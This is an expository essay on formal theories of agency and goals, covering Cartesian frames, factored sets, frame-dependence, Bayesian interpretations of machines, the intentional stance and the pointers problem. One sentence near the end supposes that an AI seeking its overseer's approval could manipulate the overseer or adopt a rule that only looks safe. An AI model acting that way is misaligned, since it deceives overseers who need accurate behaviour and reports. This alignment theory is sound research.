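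*Functors and Coarse Worlds* (Garrabrant, 2020) gives the example of an AI that must say whether a given number is prime. The AI can work out the answer, which makes it run hot, and then answer correctly or incorrectly. It can give a fixed answer without thinking and stay cool. It can also waste energy and then give a fixed answer. In the table, each world's first letter records whether the number was prime (P) or not (N), the second whether the answer was accurate (A) or inaccurate (I), and the third whether the AI ended up hot (H) or cool (C).

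| | prime number | non-prime number | without the temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| compute, answer correctly | PAH | NAH | PA, NA |
| compute, answer incorrectly | PIH | NIH | PI, NI |
| say "prime", stay cool | PAC | NIC | PA, NI |
| say "not prime", stay cool | PIC | NAC | PI, NA |
| say "prime", waste energy | PAH | NIH | PA, NI |
| say "not prime", waste energy | PIH | NAH | PI, NA |

An agent controls a property in the detailed description exactly when it controls the matching property in the coarse one. The first row ensures an accurate answer and the second prevents one, whether or not we record the temperature. In general, a detailed row lies inside $S$ exactly when its coarse version lies inside $T$.

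Observation carries over from a more detailed description to a less detailed one, but not always the other way. Without the temperature, the last two rows duplicate the two above them, and the four that remain cover every combination of accurate and inaccurate answers, so the AI observes whether the number is prime. With the temperature included, combining the two rows in which the AI stays cool would require a row that contains PAC and NAC, so that the AI answers correctly every time and stays cool. No such row exists, so in the more detailed description the AI doesn't observe whether the number is prime.

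An observation always survives coarsening, because a row that copied two others exactly still copies them after we remove detail. It may not survive added detail, which may distinguish a system that checks a fact from one that happened to do the same thing without checking.

The example also shows that an agent can lose an observation when it gains the option to save energy. If we remove the AI's two cool options, the four remaining hot rows cover every combination, and the AI observes whether the number is prime even in the detailed description.

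Garrabrant concludes that what an agent observes depends on the level of description as well as on the agent and the thing observed. This seems to be normal for physical systems. Sensing and computing change molecules inside the system, so *E. coli* probably doesn't observe sugar in a molecule-by-molecule model, though it might in a model that tracks only sugar levels and swimming. We can use the framework to work out precisely what happens when we change the level of detail, but we don't always get the same agent. Garrabrant's theory doesn't include a way to choose the level, but Wentworth's summaries at a distance would be one.

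Control has a similar but smaller problem, since it can disappear if the coarse description has no property that matches what the agent controls. In Shah's example, the agent is the atmosphere, which can trap sunlight or not, and the environment contains ice sheets, which may melt or not. The world is hot if both happen, neutral if only one does, and cool if neither does. If these are the only three worlds, the atmosphere controls nothing, because either of its options can lead to the neutral world. If we record the sunlight and the ice separately, the atmosphere controls whether it traps sunlight.

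### Time

A row can stand for a moment's decision or a year of behaviour. But the theorem about control and observation suggests that the facts an agent can observe come earlier in time than the facts it can control.

Shah illustrates this with chess, but the tables are easier to count in a much smaller game. Alice makes one of two moves, Bob replies with one of two, and Alice again makes one of two. Alice has 8 options (two first moves, and four ways for her second move to depend on Bob's reply), while Bob has 4. One of Bob's options is to copy Alice's first move. In the column for that option, his move differs from row to row, so by the rule about columns Alice can't observe it, even though her second move can depend on it.

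To represent this, we *externalize* her first move, which means transferring it from the agent to the environment. Once we delete duplicates, each of the 4 columns specifies a first move and a reply, and the 16 rows are all the ways her last move can depend on them. In this new frame, Alice observes Bob's move but no longer controls her own first move. A longer game gives a sequence of such frames, each a subagent of the one before, in which the agent gradually loses control and gains observations.

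### Finite factored sets

Garrabrant published a successor to the theory, *finite factored sets*, in 2021. In AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, he explains that he was dissatisfied with Cartesian frames because they assumed two important things. One was the function from pairs of options to worlds. The other was the product $A\times E$, which presupposes that we can vary the agent's option and the environment's option independently.

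A finite factored set starts with a finite set of worlds and derives the product from ways of dividing that set. A *partition* divides the set into non-overlapping parts, and we can think of it as a question whose answers are the parts. A *factorization* is a set of nontrivial questions such that every combination of answers picks out exactly one world. For example, if the worlds are the 32 strings of five bits, the five questions "What is the first bit?", "What is the second bit?" and so on form a factorization.

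One factorization of the four umbrella worlds consists of the questions "Is there an umbrella?" and "Is it raining?". Another consists of "Is there an umbrella?" and "Does the umbrella match the weather?", since the answers to these two questions also determine the world.

The factors determine which questions come before others in time. The *history* of a question is the smallest set of factors that determines its answer, and one question comes before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's. If the factors are umbrella and rain, the question of whether they match comes after both. If the factors are instead umbrella and match, the question of whether it rains comes after the other two, which seems absurd.

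We can sometimes use data to rule out the absurd version, because we can interpret factors as independent sources of randomness. Suppose it rains on 30% of days and the person takes an umbrella on half of all days, whatever the weather. Her choice matches the weather on 30% of the days she carries the umbrella and on 70% of the days she doesn't. Whether she carries it and whether her choice matches the weather are therefore not independent, so they can't both be factors. But if it rains on exactly half of all days, any two of rain, umbrella and match are independent, and we can't tell from the frequencies which two to choose as factors.

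Pearl's method also infers time from statistics, but it starts from a given list of variables. Garrabrant rejects the idea that some variables are more real than others that carry the same information, and he wants a method that can handle variables that are coarse copies of others. The problem he has in mind involves a Go player whose prediction of what will follow a move affects which move she makes, which in turn affects what actually follows. If we draw the prediction as an effect of the outcome, the arrows form a loop. In a factored set, a coarse version of an event can't come later than the detailed version, because any factors that settle the detailed version also settle the coarse one. So if the prediction is a coarse version of the outcome, it can come first, and there is no loop.

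The new setting also changes the definition of a subagent. A part is a subagent of a team if the team's output screens the part off from the world. For example, if a committee's discussions affect the world only through its official decisions, the decisions screen off the discussions. This condition is close to a Markov blanket and has the same awkward symmetry, here between the subagent and the world. When Daniel Filan asks whether restricting what counts as an agent would break the symmetry, Garrabrant answers that he would rather not have to decide what counts. He adds that he is slightly *more* confused about how to define an agent than he was with Cartesian frames. He tentatively suggests that an agent might be something whose internal order of time differs from the physical one, as when the meal someone will eat this evening "causes" her to drive to the shop now.

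### Where the rows come from

Shah welcomes Cartesian frames as the first nice formalization of a long-running discussion in AI safety about where to draw the line around an agent. He particularly likes being able to compare different lines. He could reconstruct most of the results without reading the proofs, which he takes as a good sign. He left the general definition of a subagent out of his summary because he found it too unintuitive. He also warns readers not to expect a method for finding agents in a neural network.

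The warning is justified. With four worlds, there are $4^4=256$ ways to fill in a two-by-two table, and each is a legitimate frame. The atmosphere has a frame, and so would a boulder. Swapping rows and columns turns any environment into an agent. Garrabrant presents this symmetry as a feature of the theory, but it means that we can't tell from a frame which side should be called the agent. It is a separate question whether this shows that agency itself depends on the frame.

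A deeper difficulty is that the theory starts by assuming the agent is free to choose, so, as Shah notes, we can't apply it directly to deterministic physical laws. If we know a bacterium's exact starting state and the laws are deterministic, there is only one possible world and the table has a single cell. To add a second row, we have to say what would have happened if the bacterium had done something else. The five-and-ten problem shows how hard this can be, and we have to do it before we can write down a Cartesian frame. Shah thinks frames describe agency from the inside, once we have decided to treat part of the world as making choices. That is a reasonable use, but it doesn't answer Wentworth's question about physical systems.

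The tables also contain no probabilities, so the driver can't choose between her first two roads from the ratings alone. If the chance of sun is 80% and the chance of cloud 20%, the seaside road has an expected rating of 6.6, which is higher than the highway's 5. If the three kinds of weather are equally likely, its expected rating is only 4.3. Garrabrant and colleagues list probabilities as work still to do, and expect utilities to be easier to add, as the snack example suggests. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* anticipates this complaint by saying that the theory is about what an agent *could* do, and that an account of what it does or should do can come later. This is a fair reason to leave goals and probabilities for later, but it doesn't apply to counterfactuals, which the theory needs from the start.

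Later work has mostly used the framework as a vocabulary. Critch links to it in his series on boundaries, although his definitions rely on mutual information, which frames don't have. Garrabrant and colleagues propose applying it to groups, by treating a group as an agent with its own options and asking whether rational members make a rational group. They also propose applying it to a question raised by the statistician Leonard Savage. People make decisions using simplified models of their situation, and Savage asked what guarantees that the best act in such a model is also the best in a more detailed one. This question can be stated exactly with Cartesian frames, since both models are tables and a function connects them, but the paper doesn't derive such a guarantee.

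## Whether being an agent is a fact about a system

Garrabrant's theory allows a frame for the atmosphere, a boulder or anything else. If we choose where an agent ends, we may also be choosing whether there is an agent at all. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) defend this view in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, where they claim that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a *reference frame*. Wentworth takes nearly the opposite view, at least about some systems.

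### The argument for frame-dependence

The argument has three steps.

1. A system has agency only if it meets four conditions, which come largely from a 2009 paper by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. It has a boundary that makes it an individual, it is the source of its own actions, it has goals or norms, and it adapts what it does in the light of those goals.
2. Whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior commitment by the observer. The observer has to decide where the boundary runs, which causal variables to include, what counts as a meaningful goal and what counts as adaptation. A reference frame is a set of these four commitments.
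3. Therefore, whether a system has agency depends on the reference frame.

Step 2 is most plausible for the boundary. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person holds a stick, which we can treat as part of her or as part of her surroundings, depending on what she is doing with it. One might object that a person and a person with a stick are different systems, so it is unsurprising if their properties differ. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that their case doesn't rest on the boundary alone.

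They illustrate the source of action by contrasting a bird that flaps its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. The energy that topples the wall came from outside it, but so did the bird's energy, which came from food, so energy alone can't be the criterion. They then cite work on causal graphs, in which the same situation may contain an agent under one choice of variables and none under another. This work shows that such cases exist, but not that all choices of variables are equally good. A causal graph predicts the results of interventions, and some choices of variables will give wrong predictions.

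The condition about goals matters most. It is as easy to invent a goal for a broken thermostat as for a rock, and a reward function that assigns zero to everything is consistent with any behaviour. To exclude such goals, researchers add a principle such as a preference for simple rewards, and Abel and colleagues count this principle as part of the frame. But the examples concern only behaviour, so Wentworth's reply about inspecting the mechanism still applies.

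On adaptivity, they follow the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A fixed rule that maps readings to actions is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if only a change in the rule does. That seems right, but it may only mean that "adaptive" is an incomplete description, like "nearby". Once we specify what the system must adapt to and what counts as adapting, whether it adapts is a fact about the system.

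Step 3 also doesn't follow from steps 1 and 2 alone, because a combination of conditions may not depend on the frame even if each condition does. Whether a passenger is moving north depends on the frame, and so does whether he is moving south, but he isn't moving both north and south in any frame. To conclude that a particular system's agency depends on the frame, we need one reasonable frame in which it meets all four conditions and another in which it fails at least one. Both frames probably exist for a thermostat, but this is less clear for a healthy adult or a lump of granite. The paper's supporting claims are only about "many" or "nearly all" systems, or about the existence of some cases. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they give neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a formal proof.

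### Relative or arbitrary

Velocity depends on a frame too. If a train travels at 30 metres per second and a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second relative to the carriage, he moves at 31 metres per second relative to the track. Once we name the frame, his speed is a matter of fact, and we can convert it from the carriage's frame to the track's by adding 30. Some quantities are the same in both frames, such as how quickly he is gaining on the person ahead of him.

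Once we fix a boundary, a list of variables and precise standards for goals and adaptation, whether a thermostat is an agent is a matter of fact. But we have no general rule for converting the answer under one set of choices into the answer under another. Garrabrant's results about describing worlds more coarsely are perhaps the closest, but they cover only control and observation in Cartesian frames. We also don't know of a useful quantity that stays the same under every reasonable set of choices.

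The comparison also fits some parts of a reference frame better than others. Boundaries and variables are ways of describing a system, much as coordinates are, but what counts as a "meaningful" goal is a standard, like the height above which we call someone tall. Two people can disagree about whether a man of 180 cm is tall while agreeing on all his measurements. Likewise, if a lax enough standard makes a rock an agent, we have learned only about the standard.

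So the argument gives good reason to call agency relative. Abel and colleagues also make the much stronger claim that the choice of each commitment is arbitrary. But they suggest choosing frames by their predictive or explanatory power, and if some such principle is defensible, the choice isn't arbitrary.

### Embedded Naive Bayes

A commenter raised a similar objection to Wentworth's *E. coli* problem, arguing that there is no such thing as *the* wants of *E. coli*. In the commenter's view, we ascribe wants to it because doing so is a convenient way to think about something complicated, and several ascriptions may each have their advantages. Wentworth answered that some systems implement a given probabilistic model and others do not, in a completely unambiguous sense, and pointed to his post *Embedded Naive Bayes*.

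*Naive Bayes* is a model in which one hidden cause produces several pieces of evidence that are independent given that cause. Suppose three sensors respond to earthquakes, and an earthquake is initially as likely as not. Sensor A is right nine times in ten, so it multiplies the odds of an earthquake by 9 if it fires and divides them by 9 if it doesn't. Sensors B and C are each right three times in four, so their factor is 3. Taking logarithms in base 3 turns the multiplication into addition, with A contributing +2 or −2 and B and C each contributing +1 or −1. If A and B fire and C doesn't, the total is 2 and the odds are 9 to 1. If only A fires, the total is 0 and the odds are even.

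A technician who has never heard of Bayes might build a box that adds up exactly these scores, because A seems about twice as trustworthy as the others. The box would then do the same calculation as the statistician. In general, a device with inputs $x_1,\ldots,x_n$ passes the test if we can write its output as

$$f(x_1,\ldots,x_n)=g\big(s_1(x_1)+\cdots+s_n(x_n)\big),$$

where each $s_i$ is a score for one input and $g$ is an increasing function.

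Some devices fail the test, such as a hallway light with a switch at each end that is on when exactly one switch is up. Raising the first switch turns the light on if the second is down, and off if the second is up. In a naive Bayes model, a given signal always shifts the conclusion in the same direction, so no choice of scores fits the light. This is a fact about the wiring, whatever stance we take towards the light. Wentworth adds that the test also works approximately, since a system that nearly satisfies the equation uses nearly the corresponding model.

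However, the test depends heavily on $g$ being increasing. If $g$ could be any function, we could give the inputs scores of 1, 2, 4 and so on, so that every combination had its own total, and choose a $g$ that maps each total to the right output. Every device with on–off inputs would then pass, including the light. A commenter raised a related worry about trivial solutions in which the functions are constants. Wentworth agreed that he had left out some assumptions because he wasn't yet convinced which were right. He said mathematicians usually assume the functions are monotonic more for convenience than on principle.

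A device that passes may also fit more than one model. If we read the same scores in base 9, sensor A is right 98.8% of the time and the other two are each right 90% of the time. A box that displays only the total fits both readings, but a box that displays a probability would fit only one. The equation also doesn't specify whether the hidden cause is an earthquake or a passing lorry.

The commenter argued that models of a person as an agent predict her surprisingly well, but so do models of the person together with her phone, or of systems a little above or below her in scale. Wentworth expects that also requiring closure, the property that Rosas and colleagues study, would rule out most of these alternatives. The standard equations for fluids are closed for the average density and momentum in each small region, but would not be if we kept a few more statistics or dropped some. He expects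 humans to have an equally special description, one that includes *wants* and has few close alternatives, but so far this is only an expectation.

### Interpretation maps

Embedded Naive Bayes concerns what a device does with one batch of evidence. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) ask when we can attribute beliefs to a system that changes over time. Their *machine* has a set of states and a set of inputs, and each input may change the machine's state. An *interpretation map* $\psi$ assigns to each machine state $y$ a probability distribution $\psi(h\mid y)$ over hidden states $h$ of the world. The interpretation also includes a *model* $\kappa(h',s\mid h)$, the probability that the world moves from $h$ to $h'$ and produces input $s$.

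Before the input arrives, the attributed beliefs give a joint probability to the next hidden state and the input:

$$P_y(h',s)=\sum_h \psi(h\mid y)\,\kappa(h',s\mid h).$$

The interpretation is *consistent* if

$$P_y(h',s)=P_y(s)\,\psi(h'\mid y')$$

whenever the machine can move from $y$ to $y'$ on input $s$. This is Bayes' rule, with the machine's new state standing for the updated belief.

A controller that remembers only the last thermometer reading has two states, C after "cold" and W after "warm". Suppose that in the model the room is cold or warm with equal probability each minute, independently of earlier minutes, and the reading is right with probability $q$. We interpret C as a belief of $q$ that the room is cold, and W as a belief of $1-q$. The joint probability of a cold room and the reading "cold" is $q/2$, and the probability of that reading is 1/2, so the probability of a cold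 room given the reading is $q$, which matches the belief assigned to C. This works for every value of $q$, so we can interpret the same machine as 60% confident, 90% confident or certain. With $q=0.5$, both states stand for the same belief and the interpretation is trivial.

The condition does exclude some interpretations. Suppose that in the model a room stays as it is with probability 0.8, and readings are right nine times in ten. If C stands for a 90% belief that the room is cold, another "cold" reading should raise that belief to 96%. If W stands for a 10% belief, a "cold" reading should raise it to 76%. The machine ends up in C in both cases, but C can't stand for both numbers, so a machine with two states has too little memory for this model.

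Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add goals. The machine now produces an action in each state, and the interpretation includes a reward. The machine's beliefs must be consistent, and its action in each state must be optimal given the belief for that state. Biehl and Virgo call the machine *together with* such an interpretation an agent. To prove that examples exist, they built one from the known solution of a decision problem that Edward Sondik published in 1978. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability of one of two hidden states, and its action changes when that number crosses 0.1188.

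In the heater example, let C switch the heater on and W switch it off. An analyst might say that the controller is 90% sure of the room's state and gains 1 whenever the heater setting suits the room. In state C, heating is then worth 0.9 and not heating 0.1, so the controller should pay up to 0.8 for a minute's fuel. A second analyst might say that the controller is 70% sure and gains 2. Heating is then worth 1.4 and not heating 0.6, so it should again pay up to 0.8. The second analyst attributes less confidence and higher stakes to the controller, but both analysts would predict the same behaviour even if the controller had a fuel-price input and we could test every price.

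A third analyst could say that the thermometer is usually wrong and that the controller wants to heat warm rooms. Mathematically, this is the first interpretation with the labels "cold" and "warm" swapped. The two interpretations differ only if we tie the labels to actual rooms. Neither paper requires this, so that systems can have beliefs that are consistent but false. If we required beliefs to be true in the machine's normal surroundings, we could reject the third analyst's interpretation, but we could no longer describe a system that is systematically mistaken.

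Noise causes a different problem. Virgo and colleagues prove that if every state can follow every other state on any input, however rarely, all states must stand for the same belief. If noise put our controller in the wrong state even once in a million readings, the controller would lose all its interesting interpretations. Molecules in a cell are far noisier than that. Virgo and colleagues expect similar conditions to exist for approximate inference, and we would need those conditions for real organisms.

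### Every good regulator can be interpreted as having a model

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed in the title of a 1970 paper that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Their theorem covers only regulators that are not needlessly complex. Researchers in artificial life have since built many systems that do their jobs with no apparent model. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that covers all good regulators, but it uses a different notion of having a model.

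The agent has states $X$ and the environment has states $Y$. Both are deterministic. An observer picks a *good set* $G$ of pairs $(x,y)$, such as all those in which the room is between 19 °C and 22 °C. The agent is a good regulator if there is a *regulating set* $R$ that is non-empty, lies inside $G$ and is closed, meaning that a system that starts in $R$ never leaves it. The observer then attributes to an agent in state $x$ the belief

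$$\psi(x)=\{\,y : (x,y)\in R\,\}.$$

This belief is a set of possible environment states, without probabilities. When the agent acts and receives an input, the observer works out which environment states are still possible. To be consistent, the belief attached to the agent's next state must include all of them. It may also include states that have been ruled out, which amounts to forgetting.

Suppose a heater raises the temperature by one degree per step when it is on, and the room loses one degree per step when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on after a reading of 20 °C or below and off after a reading of 21 °C or above. If it starts with the heater on at 20 °C, the system alternates between (on, 20) and (off, 21) forever. These two pairs form a regulating set, under which the thermostat is always certain of the temperature. The largest regulating set allows 19, 20 or 21 °C with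 the heater on and 20, 21 or 22 °C with it off, and under this set the same thermostat with the same goal is never certain of the temperature.

The theorem states that an agent is a good regulator with sets $G$ and $R$ exactly when the beliefs from $R$ are consistent, at least one of them is non-empty, and they always imply that the goal from $G$ is satisfied. The proof is short because the two descriptions differ only in notation. Closure of $R$ becomes consistency of the beliefs, and $R$ lying inside $G$ becomes the belief that the goal is satisfied.

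The theorem is so general that it applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief attributed to it is always the same, that the world is somewhere in $R$. Virgo and colleagues accept this and call the model trivial. At the other extreme, they imagine a detective whose attributed beliefs change with every clue. They don't yet have a measure of where a system lies between these extremes, and they would need one to exclude objects like rocks.

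They also say that the observer must choose which system to treat as the agent, what it is trying to do, and how to interpret the system as doing that. In the thermostat example, these choices are the boundary, $G$ and $R$. They suggest that studying every possible choice at once, or scoring the choices numerically, might remove the observer.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's position lies between Abel's and Wentworth's. In the *physical stance*, we predict a system from the laws that govern its parts. In the *intentional stance*, we ignore the parts and predict that the system will do whatever is rational given certain beliefs and desires. As Biehl and Virgo summarise him, we should interpret a system as an agent if the intentional stance improves our predictions. We can choose whether to take the stance, but how well it predicts depends on the system. Virgo and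 colleagues similarly cite Dennett's work on "real patterns" to argue that the patterns which make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system.

It is pointless to say that a rock wants to stay put, because "it stays put" predicts just as much. Attributing desires to a thermostat is hardly more useful, since "the heater comes on after a cold reading" predicts its behavior equally well. Talking about goals becomes useful when a system can reach the same result by many routes. If we know that a commuter wants to be at work by nine, we can predict that she will take the bus when the trains are cancelled, without needing a list of her responses to every disruption.

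Dennett's test depends on the observer's knowledge and computing power, because these affect how much a stance improves predictions. An observer who could compute the path of every molecule would predict no better by attributing goals to the system, but observers with similar limits should mostly agree. Biehl and Virgo's test avoids this dependence by requiring an interpretation to be consistent rather than to predict well, and as a result it accepts many more interpretations.

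*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) examines what can be inferred from a system's behaviour alone. It assumes that a theorist knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, but nothing about its internal workings. The theorist attributes to the system a *teleo-environment*, an imagined world that receives the system's actions, returns inputs and sometimes produces a success signal that the system does not receive. The attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour maximises the probability of at least one success.

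Every system has at least one permissible attribution. A behaviour is the only optimal one for some teleo-environment exactly when it is deterministic. For any deterministic behaviour, we can imagine a world in which the slightest deviation makes success impossible. Random behaviour can't be uniquely optimal, because it is a mixture of deterministic behaviours that would each do as well. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), contains the formal treatment. McGregor and colleagues describe the result as a kind of no-go theorem. If agents are systems that behave optimally for some goal, their behaviour has no special features by which we could identify them.

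A system's beliefs are also hard to separate from its goals. In one of their examples, the system needs only one success. If it succeeds on the first step, it enters world X, where action A would bring a second success. If it fails, it enters world Y, where only action B brings success. It can't tell the worlds apart, and X is nine times as likely as Y. But in X it has already succeeded, so its choice matters only in Y, and it should always take B. It therefore acts as though it were certain of being in Y, and an analyst who inferred its beliefs from its actions without allowing for its goal would get them badly wrong.

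McGregor and colleagues acknowledge they have no way to tell which attributions are better. They regard this as a crucial gap because Dennett thought the intentional stance was more productive for some systems than for others. They suspect the answer involves limits on memory and computation. This seems promising, since describing a world in which every wrong move is fatal takes as long as describing the behaviour that world is supposed to explain.

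### Agents as computations

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel treat an agent as a computation instead of a region of space. Their hypotheses cover both the physical state of the world and the results of computations, and different hypotheses may use different kinds of physical state. An operation called the *bridge transform* determines from such a hypothesis, roughly, which computations the physical universe runs. An agent can then ask where in the universe its own program is running, without assuming that it has fixed input and output channels. On this view, two machines that run the same program are one agent in two places. This fits the example of the laptop with a distant copy, which was a problem for boundaries based on information.

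The theory requires *infra-Bayesian* hypotheses, which use sets of probability distributions to represent uncertainty without exact odds. With ordinary probabilities, the bridge transform would imply that more or less every program is always running. Even if the transform works as intended, it determines only whether the universe runs a given program, not which programs are agents. In her later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy writes that the strongest objection is a different one, an apparent conflict between human preferences and the theory's *monotonicity principle*. Under this principle, an agent can never prefer that a computation not run, but most people would prefer that nobody simulate a mind in agony. Kosoy writes that every solution she knows requires accepting a strange philosophical conclusion, but she still considers the theory her best guess.

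### What would count as evidence

Virgo and his co-authors agree with Wentworth that whether a particular interpretation fits a machine is an empirical question, but they deny that the machine's dynamics determine a single interpretation. So the dispute is mostly about how many interpretations fit, and whether those interpretations are translations of one another.

Wentworth's view would gain support if fewer interpretations survived as systems became richer. The two analysts of the heater disagreed about whether its controller was 90% or 70% sure, in state C, that the room was cold. Suppose the controller could also buy a ticket that pays one unit of fuel if the room is cold. In state C, it should pay up to 0.9 units under one interpretation and 0.7 under the other, so its purchases would show which was right (provided fuel is worth the same to it in cold and warm rooms). A system that uses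 the same belief for several kinds of decision, as people and some animals constantly do, leaves analysts less freedom than a thermostat does. The evidence would be stronger still if separate teams, working from the same mechanism, reported the same goals and correctly predicted what the system would do in situations none of them had seen.

The most direct evidence for the other side would be the formal proof that Abel and colleagues have yet to give. They would need to define a reasonable frame in a way that excludes silly ones, and prove that reasonable frames still lead to different conclusions about a system even when we know its mechanism. The no-go theorem doesn't do this, because it concerns only behaviour and allows worlds built solely to fit that behaviour.

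Suppose *E. coli* swims towards a chemical that fits its sugar receptors but that it can't digest. We could say that the cell wants sugar and is mistaken, or that it wants its receptors occupied and has succeeded. If the cell later learns to ignore the chemical because it is starving, the first description is better. If nothing inside the cell ever responds to the difference between the chemical and sugar, no experiment on the cell can decide between the two descriptions. We could appeal to the cell's evolutionary history, but then the goal would no longer be a fact about the cell alone.

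## Goals about abstract things

If *E. coli* wants sugar, its goal concerns the water around it. If it wants its receptors occupied, its goal concerns its own surface. We can write either goal as a *utility function* $u$, which assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When the results of an action are uncertain, the standard agent picks the action $a$ with the highest *expected utility*, an average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities:

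$$EU(a)=\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,u(o).$$

Suppose a cell finds sugar with probability 0.7 if it swims on and 0.5 if it tumbles, and that finding sugar has utility 1 and anything else has utility 0. Swimming on has an expected utility of 0.7 and tumbling 0.5, so a cell that maximizes expected utility swims on. If we double every utility and add 5, the expected utilities become 6.4 and 6, and the cell still swims on. Its choice depends only on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities, not on their absolute values.

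### Utility functions that fit everything

The definition doesn't restrict what counts as an outcome. If a whole history of observations and actions can count, every behaviour maximises some utility function. Let $\pi$ be the rule that a system in fact follows, whatever it is, and score each history $h$ by

$$u(h)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if every action in }h\text{ is the one that }\pi\text{ prescribes}\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

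A system that follows $\pi$ is certain to get a utility of 1, the maximum. This works for a thermostat, a broken thermostat and a rock. McGregor and colleagues reached a similar result by inventing a world to suit the behaviour, but here we invent only the goal, and the world can be anything. We can't use such a utility function to predict what a system will do, because we can't write it down until we know what the system would do in every situation.

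The objection is weaker if we limit what $u$ can depend on. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* gives the example of an environment with one switch that the agent can toggle or leave alone. An agent that always toggles it can't be maximising a utility function over the switch's positions, because it would stop once it reached the better one. This assumes that the agent prefers one position, since any behaviour would be optimal if it were indifferent, and that its preference stays the same. An agent that wants the switch up at even steps and down at odd ones would toggle it forever.

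Even with a restricted class of models, many may fit. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth describes searching for a naive Bayes model in the equations that biologists had fitted to the way *E. coli* steers. The conditions were linear and so easy to solve, but the solution was extremely unstable numerically because the data left the model badly underdetermined. He concluded that the search lacked some constraints, and suggests that one of them is that the variables in an agent's model should correspond to things in its environment, as we normally expect.

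### Which side of the boundary the goal is on

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* modifies the POMDP by removing the reward and giving the agent internal states. Four maps form a loop: *observe* turns an external state into an observation, *orient* turns the observation into an internal state, *decide* turns the internal state into an action, and *execute* turns the action into a new external state.

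A utility function can depend on external states, observations, internal states, actions, or a mixture of these. Someone who wants strangers to live well, even if she never hears of them, has a goal about external states. Someone who would happily move into a perfect virtual reality has a goal about observations. A meditator who wants only inner peace has a goal about internal states, and a robot that wants only to twitch has a goal about actions.

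Whether a goal is about the environment, the agent's senses or the agent itself depends on where we draw the boundary. Suppose the goal of the thermostat's controller is for the thermometer to read "warm". The reading is an external state if we draw the boundary behind the thermometer, an observation if we draw it at the thermometer, and an internal state if we draw it around the thermometer and the controller together.

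If the goal must concern the environment, moving the boundary between agent and environment can change the goal. Suppose the controller can run either the room heater or a tiny heater next to the thermometer's bulb. The room heater always warms the room, and the thermometer then reads "warm" with probability 0.9. The tiny heater always makes the thermometer read "warm" but leaves the room cold.

| Goal | room heater | tiny heater |
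|---|---|---|
| the room is warm | 1 | 0 |
| the thermometer reads "warm" | 0.9 | 1 |

Both rows describe goals about the environment if the thermometer is outside the boundary, but only the first row does if the thermometer is inside. In that case, a controller that uses the tiny heater no longer seems to have a goal about the outside world. If we remove the tiny heater, the same action is best for both goals, so we can't tell which goal the controller has by watching it.

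*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* concedes that it is unclear what a real thermostat's goal is about. The thermostat responds only to the air around its sensor, so it is a stretch to say that it has a goal about the room. Its readings correspond one to one with its internal states, so a goal about the readings is as simple as a goal about the states.

People seem easier to classify. In the same post, Alice refuses to enter a perfect simulation. It is simpler to say that she cares about the world than that she cares only about her observations, because the second explanation needs a special clause saying that she intensely dislikes the observation of going in, and another for each drug she turns down. According to the post, nobody yet knows the right measure of simplicity.

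A goal can also concern one of the maps. An agent that wants its overseer's approval has a reason to manipulate the overseer. If it instead wants to have the decision rule the overseer would approve of, it has no direct reason to manipulate them, though it may settle on a rule that only looks safe.

### The pointers problem

Alice's world can't be a complete list of particles, though. People cared about trees and friends long before anyone had heard of quantum fields, and they still care about them without knowing the exact state of a single leaf. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth represents a person as a Bayesian reasoner with a causal model $M$. Her sense data $x$ are observed, whereas trees, cars and other people are latent variables $\Lambda$ that she infers from the data. Her utility function takes the latents as its input:

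$$EU_M(a)=\sum_{\lambda}P_M\big(\lambda\mid x,\mathrm{do}(a)\big)\,u(\lambda).$$

Here $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that she sets the action from outside, as in a causal graph, instead of treating it as evidence.

She may never learn the true value of $u$. For example, she can prefer that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, without ever finding out whether he is. She also doesn't need to calculate all of $u$ to make a decision. She can compare two actions using only the variables they affect, so she can care about people she has never thought of.

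A person's choices don't show how much she values the happiness of people she can't affect. So we have to predict the rest of her values from the few that her actions do show. De Font-Reaulx calls this task the *value generalization problem* in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*.

She wants the tree she planted to *be* healthy, not just to look healthy to her. Inside $M$ this is easy to express, because $u$ takes the tree's health and not her estimate of it. Outside $M$, we have to find out what "the tree's health" refers to. Suppose another model $N$ explains the same data with different latents $\Gamma$. To use her goal there, we need a translation $\varphi$ from $\Gamma$ to $\Lambda$:

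$$EU_N(a)=\sum_{\gamma}P_N\big(\gamma\mid x,\mathrm{do}(a)\big)\,u\big(\varphi(\gamma)\big).$$

Finding the translation $\varphi$ is called the *pointers problem*. Sometimes no translation exists. If the person values the happiness of ghosts and $N$ contains no ghosts, that part of $u$ has no input. In other cases there are too many translations. The person may value a tree's health, while a forester's model has separate variables for the tree's growth, its fungal infections and its chance of surviving the winter. These are usually correlated, so she never had to decide which of them she meant by health.

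Wentworth describes a dilemma for an AI that is supposed to help a person. The AI's predictions may be wrong if it uses the person's own model of the world, but the person's utility function may not be defined in a better model.

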